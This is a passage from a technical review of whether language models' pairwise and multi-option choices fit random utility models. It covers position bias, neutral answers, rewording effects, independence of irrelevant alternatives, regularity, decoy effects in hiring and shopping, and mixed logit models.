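| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first three models seem to switch to a default label when nothing else distinguishes the options, as Mazeika and colleagues' account predicts. The last two look more like models with a constant bias. The comparison is only suggestive, because advantages of opposite sign cancel in the right-hand column and a choice between identical portfolios is unusual. The reason for always choosing A probably differs between models, so it is risky to treat every such case as indifference. Some search systems already do so. One method described in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) compares documents in both orders and records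 a tie whenever the answers disagree.

Slightly increasing the sum of money would provide another test. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If a bias is hiding a preference, it should keep answering "A" over a range of sums. Mazeika and colleagues reported only three widely spaced sums, so the width of that range is unknown.

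Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a much larger version of the car test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and checked the ranking of the versions with a separate model. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed alternatives, with the options shown in both orders. A model passes on one outcome and one alternative if the rate at which it chooses the outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

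GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases when it answered without reasoning and 59% when it reasoned first. The best result was 74%, for GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven rates counts as a failure. But a constant position bias cannot cause dips, because improving an option can only move the answer towards it in either order. Something else must be changing the models' choices, and GPT-4o's orderly answers about the car may not be typical.

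### Offering a neutral answer

If a model gives a fixed reply to express indifference, it should stop doing so once the prompt offers a neutral answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. GPT-4o rated its preference between the lives of people from each pair of countries, in both directions and with three repetitions. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when given a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair.

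Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the design of the question more than a bias in the model. This goes a little too far, because if the model were fully indifferent and always gave the same reply, averaging over both directions would leave no ranking. Unless the ranking is sampling noise, GPT-4o must slightly favour some countries.

A choice model with ties shows how the two results can fit together. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which warns that forced answers can hide indecision, cites two classic versions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). In Davidson's, the probability of a neutral answer is

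P(neutral) = ν / ( exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν )

where d is the utility gap and ν is the chooser's readiness to call a tie. With a gap of 0.4 and ν at 200, the model answers "No preference" 99% of the time. Without the neutral answer, the same gap gives one country 60% of the choices. When utility depends only weakly on the number of lives, a 60% share is enough for an exchange rate of about four to one, so a preference that almost never shows on one scale can look alarming on another.

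GPT-4o may also have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable reply to any question that ranks nationalities. Researchers could test this by offering a choice between unequal numbers of people. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference" when choosing between saving one person and saving a thousand, it would be using the neutral answer to decline the question.

People call ties much as they would if a tie meant indifference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, with a correlation of −0.58 between the tie rate and the winning margin. Researchers could run the same check on language models by comparing how often a model answers "neutral" on a pair of options with the gap between the options' scores from forced choices.

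Neutral answers are very common when models compare abstract values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between values such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral replies ranged from 48% to 100%. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "Depends". The two replies shouldn't count as the same answer, because a person who says that the choice between privacy and truthfulness depends on the case may have a firm preference in every actual case.

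Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the values using only the decisive replies, and compared these rankings with rankings from forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose between values, and about 0.7 when it could reply neutrally and those replies were excluded, apparently because many of the forced answers to the abstract questions were close to arbitrary. But when the dilemmas also offered neutral replies, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values reliably.

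Some models say that they are picking at random when a forced choice is difficult. To allow for this, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, assume that a fraction r of the answers are coin tosses and the rest follow a logit model:

P(A over B) = r/2 + (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−d))

If r is 0.2, even an overwhelmingly better option wins only 90% of the time. From that share, an ordinary logit model would estimate a gap of 2.2, however large the real gap was. The coin tosses are equally common at every gap, unlike ties in Davidson's model, which become rare as the gap grows.

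### Rewording the question

Asking each question with the options in both orders does not remove the effects of the rest of the prompt. The table shows Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion β, corrected for position, under the original wording, the compact layout and the neutral wording, which replaces "choose" with "select".

| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
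| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most cautious of the seven models under the original wording, the least cautious under the compact one and the most cautious under the neutral one. To accept a rise in standard deviation from 30% to 35% on a portfolio returning 10%, Llama would need a return of almost 14% under the original wording, barely more than 10% under the compact one and about 12% under the neutral one. The estimates for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 8B change much less, by at most about a sixth of their original values. A ranking of models by risk aversion would need to cover several wordings to be informative.

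The position bias also changed with the wording. When the two portfolios were identical, the compact layout brought Ministral's probabilities for the two labels much closer together, while the neutral wording pushed Gemma 2's further apart.

Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". The utilities fitted under these variations correlated highly with one another. The study covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so other models may be less stable.

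These results are compatible because utilities from two wordings can correlate highly across 500 very different outcomes even if the wordings often disagree about the order of two similar ones. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each outcome's utility. Utilities from two wordings will then correlate at 0.96. But if the true utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.1, each wording has a 36% chance of putting them in the wrong order.

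Rewording changes trade-off rates even more easily than it changes close rankings. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.25, a utility gap of 0.58 between two countries gave an exchange rate of ten to one. If the wording shifts all the outcomes for each country by its own random amount, with the same standard deviation of 0.2, the gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.28. A change of that size moves the rate to about 3 or about 31, while the overall correlation would still be about 0.96. A critic's rewording cut GPT-4o's rate between American and Japanese lives from 6.2 to 1.7. With this slope, that drop could have come from a change of only 0.32 in the utility gap, although the rewording also made the question's meaning clearer.

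Similarly, a change in β reverses the preferred portfolio only if the pair's break-even value lies between the old and new β. For the earlier pair with returns of 5% and 12%, that value is 0.0167, so Llama 3.1 8B favours the riskier portfolio under all three wordings. For the pair with returns of 8% and 14%, it is 0.0063, and Llama switches from the safer portfolio to the riskier one when either new wording replaces the original.

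Conclusions from survey questions often depend on small differences between answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four possible answers. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a full-text reply instead of a number. Either change often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that uses these questions to decide which country's opinions a model resembles could get a different result by listing the answers in reverse.

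Controlling for order and wording does not remove every inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models about every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using both orders, four wordings and random labels. They tested each combination of order and wording separately and in every case found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than sampling noise could explain. This condition requires that if a model usually chooses a over b and b over c, it chooses a over c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues allows some violations because it gives each item its own variance.

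Cycles are harder to fit. In one task, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. The majority of its pooled answers chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model with independent utilities can produce all three majorities.

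## What happens to choices when an option is added

Most of the choices discussed so far were between two options. Such choices can't test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. But using a fitted utility function outside the questionnaire usually requires assuming IIA. A hiring or shopping assistant seldom chooses between exactly two candidates or products, and a logit model fitted to pairs predicts choices from longer lists correctly only if IIA holds.

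### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a choice between music recordings, but transport economists retell it with buses. Suppose a commuter drives half of the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under IIA, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus must stay at one to one. The blue bus should be as popular as the red one, so each option gets a third of the trips, and driving falls from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half of the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus are then two to one, which violates IIA.

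A logit model fitted to such choices can get the ranking wrong. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows this error in reward models, which developers fit to people's choices between answers and then use to train chatbots. Suppose that 70% of people prefer long answers, and that every question offers one short answer and three nearly identical long ones. The short answer gets 30% of the choices and each long one gets about 23%, so a logit model gives the short answer the highest utility. Xu and colleagues produced this error by combining one answer from GPT-3.5 with three from GPT-4. The fitted model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. A researcher who lets a language model choose from lists with near-duplicates could get the same error.

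### What each failure rules out

Only some random utility models, including the logit, imply IIA. Buchanan and Foster make the common claim that IIA is "implied by the random utility model", but Xu and colleagues give a counterexample. Half of a population loves dogs and the other half loves cats, and each person picks the word that best describes their favourite pet. They split 50:50 when the options are "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, half still pick "dog", and the cat lovers divide evenly between "cat" and "feline". The new option doubles the odds of "dog" against "cat", which violates IIA even though everyone maximises a fixed utility function.

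The logit model can't reproduce this because it gives "cat" and "feline" independent errors, as if liking one word had nothing to do with liking the other. So if IIA fails, the simple logit model is wrong, but the chooser may still be maximising utility.

A failure of regularity, where adding an option raises the share of an existing one, is more serious because it rules out the logit, Thurstonian and mixed logit models all at once. In any random utility model, if a has the highest utility of three options in some draw, it also has the highest utility of any two that include it, so a cannot be chosen more often from the three options than from two of them. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the utilities do not depend on the menu.

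*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* studies choosers who first make a shortlist and then apply the logit rule to it. Such choosers can break regularity. If they pick evenly from the shortlist, regularity fails whenever a new option makes the shortlist shorter but leaves an earlier option on it. If adding an option reduces a shortlist of three to just one of those three, that option's share rises from 33% to 100%.

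In a reversal, the chooser picks a more often than b when only those two are offered, but picks b more often than a when c is added. A reversal rules out any model in which the chooser has a fixed ranking and is always more likely to pick the higher-ranked option. At a temperature of zero, each prompt has a single answer, so picking a from the pair and b from the three contradicts every fixed utility function. But when choices are random, a reversal can fit a random utility model, as the first of these invented examples shows.

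| What the chooser does | Shares from two options | Shares from three | IIA | Regularity | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits bus trips between red and blue | Car 45, red 55 | Car 45, red 27.5, blue 27.5 | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| Takes a more often when c is there | a 30, b 70 | a 40, b 58, c 2 | Fails | Fails | No |
| Does the same from a closer start | a 48, b 52 | a 58, b 40, c 2 | Fails | Fails | Yes |

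Either of the two stronger failures implies a failure of IIA, but neither implies the other.

### Testing all random utility models at once

Regularity is the simplest of a family of conditions that Henry David Block and Jacob Marschak derived in 1960. With four options, the next condition limits how much a new option can take. Suppose that adding c to the pair of a and b lowers a's share from 60% to 50%, a loss of 10 points. With d already on the menu, adding c lowers a's share from 55% to 40%, a loss of 15. Every addition lowers a's share, so regularity holds for a. But no random utility model fits these numbers, because c takes a win from a only in draws where a was winning and c ranks higher, and the presence of d can only make such draws rarer. In symbols, the condition is

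P(a from ab) − P(a from abc) − P(a from abd) + P(a from abcd) ≥ 0

Here the left side is 60 − 50 − 55 + 40 = −5. In a random utility model, the left side would be the probability of drawing a ranking that puts c and d above a, and a above b, so it could not be negative.

The other Block-Marschak inequalities are built the same way. Each starts with an option's share in some menu, subtracts its shares in all the menus that add one option to that menu, adds back its shares in those that add two, and so on. Under a random utility model, the result is the chance that the option ranks above everything else in the original menu and below everything outside it, so it can't be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if they all hold, some random utility model reproduces all the choice shares exactly.

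With three options, the inequalities amount to regularity. A complete test needs the choice shares for every menu of two or more options. There are 11 such menus for four options and 1,013 for ten. That is too many questions for most human subjects but practical for a language model, although each menu would have to be shown in several orders. None of the experiments described below covers every menu, so they can reject random utility models but can't establish that one fits.

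Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a narrower test in 1984, which checks only the logit model. The researcher fits the model to choices from the full menu, then drops one option along with every choice of it, and fits the model again. Under IIA, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by sampling error. For a single coefficient b with standard error s, the test statistic is

H = (b(reduced) − b(full))² / (s²(reduced) − s²(full))

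If the coefficient is 0.50 (standard error 0.04) on the full menu and 0.62 (standard error 0.05) on the reduced menu, then H = 0.0144/0.0009 = 16. This is far above 3.84, the usual threshold for one coefficient, so the test rejects the logit model.

### Why the prompt matters

For a fixed prompt, a language model's choice probabilities always satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds of "A" against "B" depend only on their scores and the temperature. If the sampler blocked "C" after the model had computed its scores, it would divide the probability of "C" between "A" and "B" in proportion to their existing probabilities.

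Deleting option C from the prompt can change the scores of "A" and "B", because the model computes all its scores from the whole text. Researchers therefore need to test whether independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds across prompts.

The Hausman-McFadden test can miss this kind of failure because both of its fits use answers to prompts that list every option. If adding a third option halved all the score gaps, both fits would give the same halved coefficients. Researchers who write their own prompts can check for this directly by asking the question with and without the third option.

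### A third portfolio that is worse than both others

Buchanan and Foster ran this comparison with portfolios. They took pairs of portfolios and added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. They then measured D, the change in the log-odds between the original two after correcting for position, and converted it into an index:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

An index of 1 means that the odds did not change. In general, the odds changed by a factor of 2/index − 1. The twelve models' indexes ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B (about a fifteenfold change) to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B (about a 1.2-fold change). Each published index is an average over many menus, so these factors are rough and slightly understate the typical change in log-odds.

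A fifteenfold change in the odds affects choices most when the odds start near even. A 50:50 split becomes 94:6. But if the model already favours one portfolio by a score gap of 8, that portfolio's share falls only from 99.97% to 99.5%, a change too small to notice in twenty answers. This explains how Buchanan and Foster can find large failures of IIA while describing the models' rankings as relatively stable.

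They designed the experiment to test IIA and did not report on regularity, but a shift that large near indifference would break regularity too. If two portfolios started at 50:50 and the odds between them shifted fifteenfold without either gaining share, the third would have to take about 47% of the answers, despite being worse than both. That is very unlikely for a model as decisive as Gemma 4.

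The scores for GPT-4o and the Claude models need more caution because they come from up to 50 sampled answers per menu. Even if IIA held exactly, two independent estimates of the same even split, each from 50 answers, would give an average index of about 0.85. This noise is smaller after averaging over orders and larger when choices are lopsided.

### How the index depends on scale

A larger scale makes D larger, so dividing D by the scale converts it back into percentage points of expected return. The table shows the converted values for the open-weight models.

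| Model | Scale | IIA index | Change in odds | Shift in return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.12 | 15-fold | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 0.32 | 5.2-fold | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 2.1-fold | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 5.1-fold | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.6-fold | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.4-fold | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.2-fold | 4.2 |

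From top to bottom, the scale falls and the index rises, except for Gemma 2. Measuring the shift in units of return nearly reverses the order of the models. Gemma 4 has the worst index but the smallest shift, while the irrelevant portfolio shifts Llama 3.1 8B by the equivalent of about four points of return. Llama's index looks good mainly because its scores respond weakly to everything about the portfolios.

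Buchanan and Foster suggest another explanation, that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the menu are related. They write that the IIA index varies closely with the index for treating identical portfolios alike, but the correlation between the two across their twelve models is only about 0.24. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has one of the strongest position biases and an IIA index of 0.80, while Gemma 2 has little position bias and an IIA index of 0.33.

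Scale is not the whole explanation either. In the copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained to different scales, raising the scale from 1 to 4 lowered the index from 0.95 to 0.50. Rescaling alone would have lowered it only to about 0.80. This estimate is rough because the index averages over menus with different shifts, but rescaling alone can't push the index below 0.79. At a scale of 1 the index is 0.05 below 1, and multiplying every shift by four can at most quadruple that gap. The shift in utility itself must therefore have grown, from about 0.10 points of return at a scale of 1 to about 0.28 at a scale of 4.

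Training can also reduce failures of IIA. Buchanan and Foster first trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion without penalising these failures, and the two models had indexes of 0.59 and 0.36. They then changed the training to penalise, among other things, any change in the gap between A and B when a worse third portfolio was added. The indexes rose to 0.80 and 0.95, even though the estimated scales also rose, which would normally lower the indexes. The test used the same kind of third option as the training, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds.

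### Near-copies and long lists

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, run in October 2026 with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. It studied Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev had to label bank customers' questions, other user requests and news stories. These labelling tasks have right answers, so the study concerns Jev's judgements rather than its preferences, but the test of IIA is the same.

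For each text, the researchers measured the log-odds between the correct label and the most plausible wrong one, first with only those two options and then with a third added. Jev's probabilities vary slightly when a question is repeated, which would look like a failure of IIA. To correct for this, they ran every option set twice and subtracted the squared differences between repeats from the squared shifts in log-odds.

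Every kind of added option moved the odds by more than this noise. The typical shift in the two main datasets ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 in log-odds, which is a 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold change in the odds. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability moved the odds of a banking label.

They also tested a version of the red bus and blue bus example by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label as an option. The table compares the results with the predictions of IIA and of elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. In Tversky's theory, the chooser repeatedly picks a feature and drops the options without it, so near-copies mainly compete with each other.

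| | Correct label | Wrong label | Its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Predicted by IIA | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept almost all of its probability, as the car does in the plausible version of the bus story. A simple logit model fails badly here, but a random utility model in which the two wordings share most of their error could fit these averages. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) proposes a fix for decision models. The fix measures how similar the options' internal representations are and discounts duplicates, so that exact copies share one option's probability.

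Rajput and colleagues leave a test of regularity to future work, but one of their results may show a small violation of it. Adding an option that resembled the wrong label raised the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one by 0.10, and the new option took only about 1% of the probability. If the two labels had started at 50% each, the correct one would have risen to almost 52%.

Reversals are also hard to count from the published results. Among the banking questions, Jev's top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases after an ordinary option was added and in 15% after a paraphrase, compared with 1% between identical calls. Some of these changes may be moves to the new option, which are not reversals.

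The distortion grew with the length of the list. When unrelated labels were used as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for 4 options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1.02 changes the odds nearly threefold. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the shifts, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than Jev's usual choice.

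Two smaller models help explain the pattern. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and its odds barely moved (by 0.01 to 0.03). Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary language model that was given all the options in one prompt, and its odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 when one option was added. Most studies of language models' preferences also put all the options in one prompt.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a follow-up from November, tested how well paired data alone predict choices from a whole list. Under IIA, the odds from separate pairs determine the probabilities for the whole list. Probabilities calculated this way differed from the measured probability of the correct option by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. The pairs predicted much more accurately which option would rank first. If the same holds for preferences, utilities fitted to pairs can predict a model's favourite from a list fairly well,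 but not how often the model will choose it.

### Decoys that favour one option

A decoy is an option added to two others that is worse than one of them, called the target, but not clearly worse than the other, called the competitor. Marketing researchers found in 1982 that adding a decoy can make people choose the target more often. This attraction effect violates regularity, so random utility models with fixed utilities rule it out, as *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out.

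Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the effect. In one prompt, the model had to hire a nurse and treat two kinds of experience as equally important.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

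The researchers presented the candidates in every order, reading token probabilities from GPT-3.5 and collecting 600 answers per question from GPT-4. Adding the decoy raised the target's share in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. The exception for GPT-4 was mechanical engineering, where the effect appeared when they gave the decoy the same degree as the target. These results violate regularity, which is stronger evidence against a stable utility function than a failure of IIA alone. Whether the decoy also reverses the top choice depends on how close the two original candidates were before it was added.

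Position bias can't explain the result. A model that always answered "A" would hire the target in half of the prompts with two candidates and a third of those with three, so adding the third candidate would lower the target's share by 17 points.

One possible explanation is that the models compare candidates by rank. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how a decoy can improve the target's rank on one attribute without improving the competitor's. Suppose a chooser counts how many others each nurse beats on each kind of experience. Without the decoy, the target and the competitor have one win each in total. Adding the decoy raises the target's total to three and the competitor's to two.

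This explanation does not cover everything GPT-4 did. Valkanova and Yordanov also found signs of a compromise effect, in which an option gains when it lies between two extremes. For example, the target's share rose when they added a third candidate with 1 year of the first skill and 8 of the second, which made the target the most balanced of the three. Counting wins does not explain this rise, because it gives all three candidates two wins each. A compromise effect violates regularity if the middle option's own share rises, as it did here, but violates only IIA if that option merely gains relative to one of its rivals.

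Warning the models about decoys made no significant difference on average. A candidate could exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name. Adding a candidate who was worse than both of the others had little effect on the models' choices. This may still be consistent with the portfolio results, because a 1.2-fold change in the odds moves an even split by only about four percentage points, so the smaller shifts in the portfolio study would have been easy to miss here.

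Utilities that depend on the menu can describe all these effects. In *DeepHalo* (2026), an option's utility is a basic value plus adjustments for the other options present. The adjustment is positive when the option clearly beats a decoy and negative when the menu contains something similar. A compromise effect needs a joint adjustment for the two extremes. Such a model can fit choices that break regularity, but it no longer gives each option a single utility.

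### The first decoy tests

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had already tested decoys with frying pans, phones, cars and property, each described by a price and a quality rating. Its score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so a positive score violates regularity. GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product and 0.05 when it was the cheaper one. Flan-T5, which Google trained to follow instructions, scored −0.18 and 0.20 respectively.

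Some of the negative scores have simple causes. The original GPT-3 almost always chose the last product listed. Its scores of −0.15 and −0.17 were close to the −0.17 expected from a model that ignores the products. Flan-T5 nearly always chose the more expensive of two products, so a decoy could hardly raise that product's share. When the decoy cost even more, Flan-T5 often switched to it, although the decoy was no better.

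Itzhak and colleagues point out that choosing A over B, but choosing B when a third option is added, fits no preference ordering. Their instruction-tuned models gave a single most likely answer to each prompt, so a large positive score suggests that many individual choices reversed this way, though the published averages don't show how many.

### Decoys in shopping

All of these decoy tests used models from 2024 or earlier and problems in which one option is obviously worse than another. Such problems tend to exaggerate the effect in people. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites shifts of 20% to 30% in human experiments, but Devine and Otto (2025) found that decoys changed preferences by only about 1% in 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores. The 2026 paper treats decoys as one of four ways to exploit shopping agents and relies on the 2023 experiment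 for evidence that decoys influence language models.

Classic decoy problems appear in textbooks, so a model may recognise them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) avoids this by using new products to test both the attraction and the compromise effect. It tests models that imitate particular people, but its approach would suit a study of a model's own choices equally well.

Newer models' product choices still depend on context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a routine purchase. Larger models and models that reasoned first were not reliably less affected. A sensible shopper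 might also spend more on a treat, and the study does not test IIA or regularity because every question had two options. But it shows that the surrounding text can change how these models value two unchanged products, and a third product would be part of that text.

Two larger experiments with shopping agents don't show whether a decoy changes the agents' choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) varied products' positions, prices, ratings and promotional labels, but did not add a product that was worse than another. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) mostly used pairs of products, with a smaller check on 20 sets of three. Being the highest rated of the three raised a product's chance of selection by 98 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 91 for GPT-5. An agent that always buys the highest-rated product has a fixed ranking, so a lower-rated decoy can't change its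 choice. A decoy test for such agents would need a target and a competitor with the same rating.

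## Mixed logit and preferences that vary between prompts

An ordinary logit model applies the same preference weights to every choice in a data set. This seldom suits data on commuters, who differ in how much they dislike waiting and traffic, so econometricians often fit a mixed logit, which averages logit models over a distribution of weights. A language model is a single chooser, but its answers also vary with the wording of the question, the task, the user and the reasoning it writes before answering. A mixed logit can describe answers pooled over these conditions, although it is less clear what the estimated distribution would represent.

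### Averaging over preference weights

Write w for a set of preference weights and x(i) for the attributes of option i, such as its price and travel time. A chooser with weights w picks option i with the logit probability

L(i | w) = exp(w·x(i)) / Σ exp(w·x(j))

where w·x(i) is the weighted sum of the attributes. A mixed logit averages this probability over a distribution of weights with density f(w):

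P(i) = ∫ L(i | w) f(w) dw

The researcher chooses the shape of f, often a normal distribution for each weight, and estimates its mean and spread. If only a few sets of weights are possible, the integral becomes a weighted sum, and econometricians call the result a latent class model.

The integral rarely has an exact solution, so a computer approximates it by simulation:

1. Guess the mean and spread of each weight.
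2. Draw several hundred sets of weights from that distribution.
3. Calculate the logit probability of each observed choice under every set, and average the results.
4. Add up the logarithms of these averages, adjust the means and spreads to raise the total, and return to step 2. Reusing the same underlying random numbers makes the total change smoothly.

### A model that can fit almost any pattern

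McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. The main idea is to multiply the original model's utilities by a large number, such as 100, so that the Gumbel errors added afterward are negligible. A gap of 0.1 between two options becomes a gap of 10, so the better one is chosen 99.995% of the time. For each possible set of tastes, the resulting logit model almost always makes the same choice as the original model. Averaging over the tastes then reproduces the original choice shares.

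Every mixed logit is a random utility model and must satisfy regularity, so no mixed logit can fit the decoy results for GPT-4, however flexible its distribution. The formula econometricians call the "mother logit" could fit them, because it lets an option's utility depend on the attributes of all the other options, as DeepHalo does. But McFadden and Train point out that it isn't necessarily consistent with any random utility model.

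Given the theorem, a close fit between a mixed logit and a language model's choices shows only that some random utility model would fit them. This is weak evidence, because with paired choices among three options, some random utility model fits two thirds of all possible results.

In practice, researchers fit less flexible versions, which can fail to reproduce some patterns of choice. Suppose three hotel rooms differ only in floor and price: the 10th floor for HK$1,600, the 18th for HK$2,400 and the 26th for HK$3,200. If utility is a weighted sum of floor and price, the middle room's utility is always the average of the other two. Its exponential is then the geometric mean of theirs, which cannot exceed their ordinary average, so the middle room gets at most a third of the choices under any weights, and therefore under any mixture of weights. But a chooser who cares a lot about avoiding the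 low floors and little about going higher could pick the middle room every time.

McFadden and Train's theorem avoids this limit by allowing extra terms, such as the square of the floor number. It does not specify which terms to add or how many, although McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which a few classes captured quite complex patterns. The theorem also does not guarantee that the data will determine the estimates.

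### Two wordings that each obey IIA

A mixed logit can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even though every logit model inside it satisfies IIA. Suppose a researcher asks a language model how it would travel, using two wordings equally often. The model chooses the car, the red bus and the blue bus in the ratio 9:1:1 under one wording and 1:9:9 under the other.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
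|---|---|---|---|
| First wording, without the blue bus | 90% | 10% | |
| Second wording, without the blue bus | 10% | 90% | |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |
| First wording, with the blue bus | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Second wording, with the blue bus | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Average | 43.5% | 28.2% | 28.2% |

Within each wording, adding the blue bus doesn't change the odds between the car and the red bus. Averaged across wordings, however, the odds are even without the blue bus and about 1.54 to 1 in favor of the car with it. The average shifts because most of the red bus's support came from the second wording, where the blue bus takes nearly half of it, while the car's support came mainly from the first, where the blue bus takes little.

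A researcher who pooled the two wordings might therefore conclude that the blue bus had changed how the model valued the other options. Testing IIA separately under each wording would show that it had not. Pooling does not explain the failures Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios, because they kept the wording the same.

Pooling answers across wordings also understates the average strength of a preference, just as averaging shares over option orders does. If the utility gap between two options is 1 under one wording and 5 under the other, an ordinary logit model fitted to the pooled answers estimates a gap of 1.8, while the average gap is 3.

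### Who are the individuals?

In a commuter survey, the distribution of weights describes how preferences vary between people. Reusens and colleagues considered a mixed logit for their hotel study but judged it "not conceptually warranted". They fitted a separate choice model to each language model's answers under one prompt configuration, so there was no population of choosers with different tastes. They attributed the variation in the answers to sampling noise.

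This argument is correct for one-token answers to a single fixed prompt. The model computes the same scores every time, so there is only one set of weights and the mixed logit reduces to an ordinary logit. The argument applies less well to the hotel data, because at temperature zero the unexplained variation comes from differences between the dilemmas. If a model gives the view more weight when the room is on a high floor, its weights vary between dilemmas. But the researchers recorded the floor, so they could add an interaction term between view and floor. That would explain the variation, whereas a mixed logit would only estimate its size.

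Pooling different prompts also makes the results depend on the mix of prompts, which the researcher usually chooses. A survey of commuters, by contrast, can sample a real population. If three quarters of the questions in the travel example used the first wording, the car's share against the red bus would rise from 50% to 70%. An average preference over prompts means more if the prompts are a sample of how people use the model.

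### The task the model is working on

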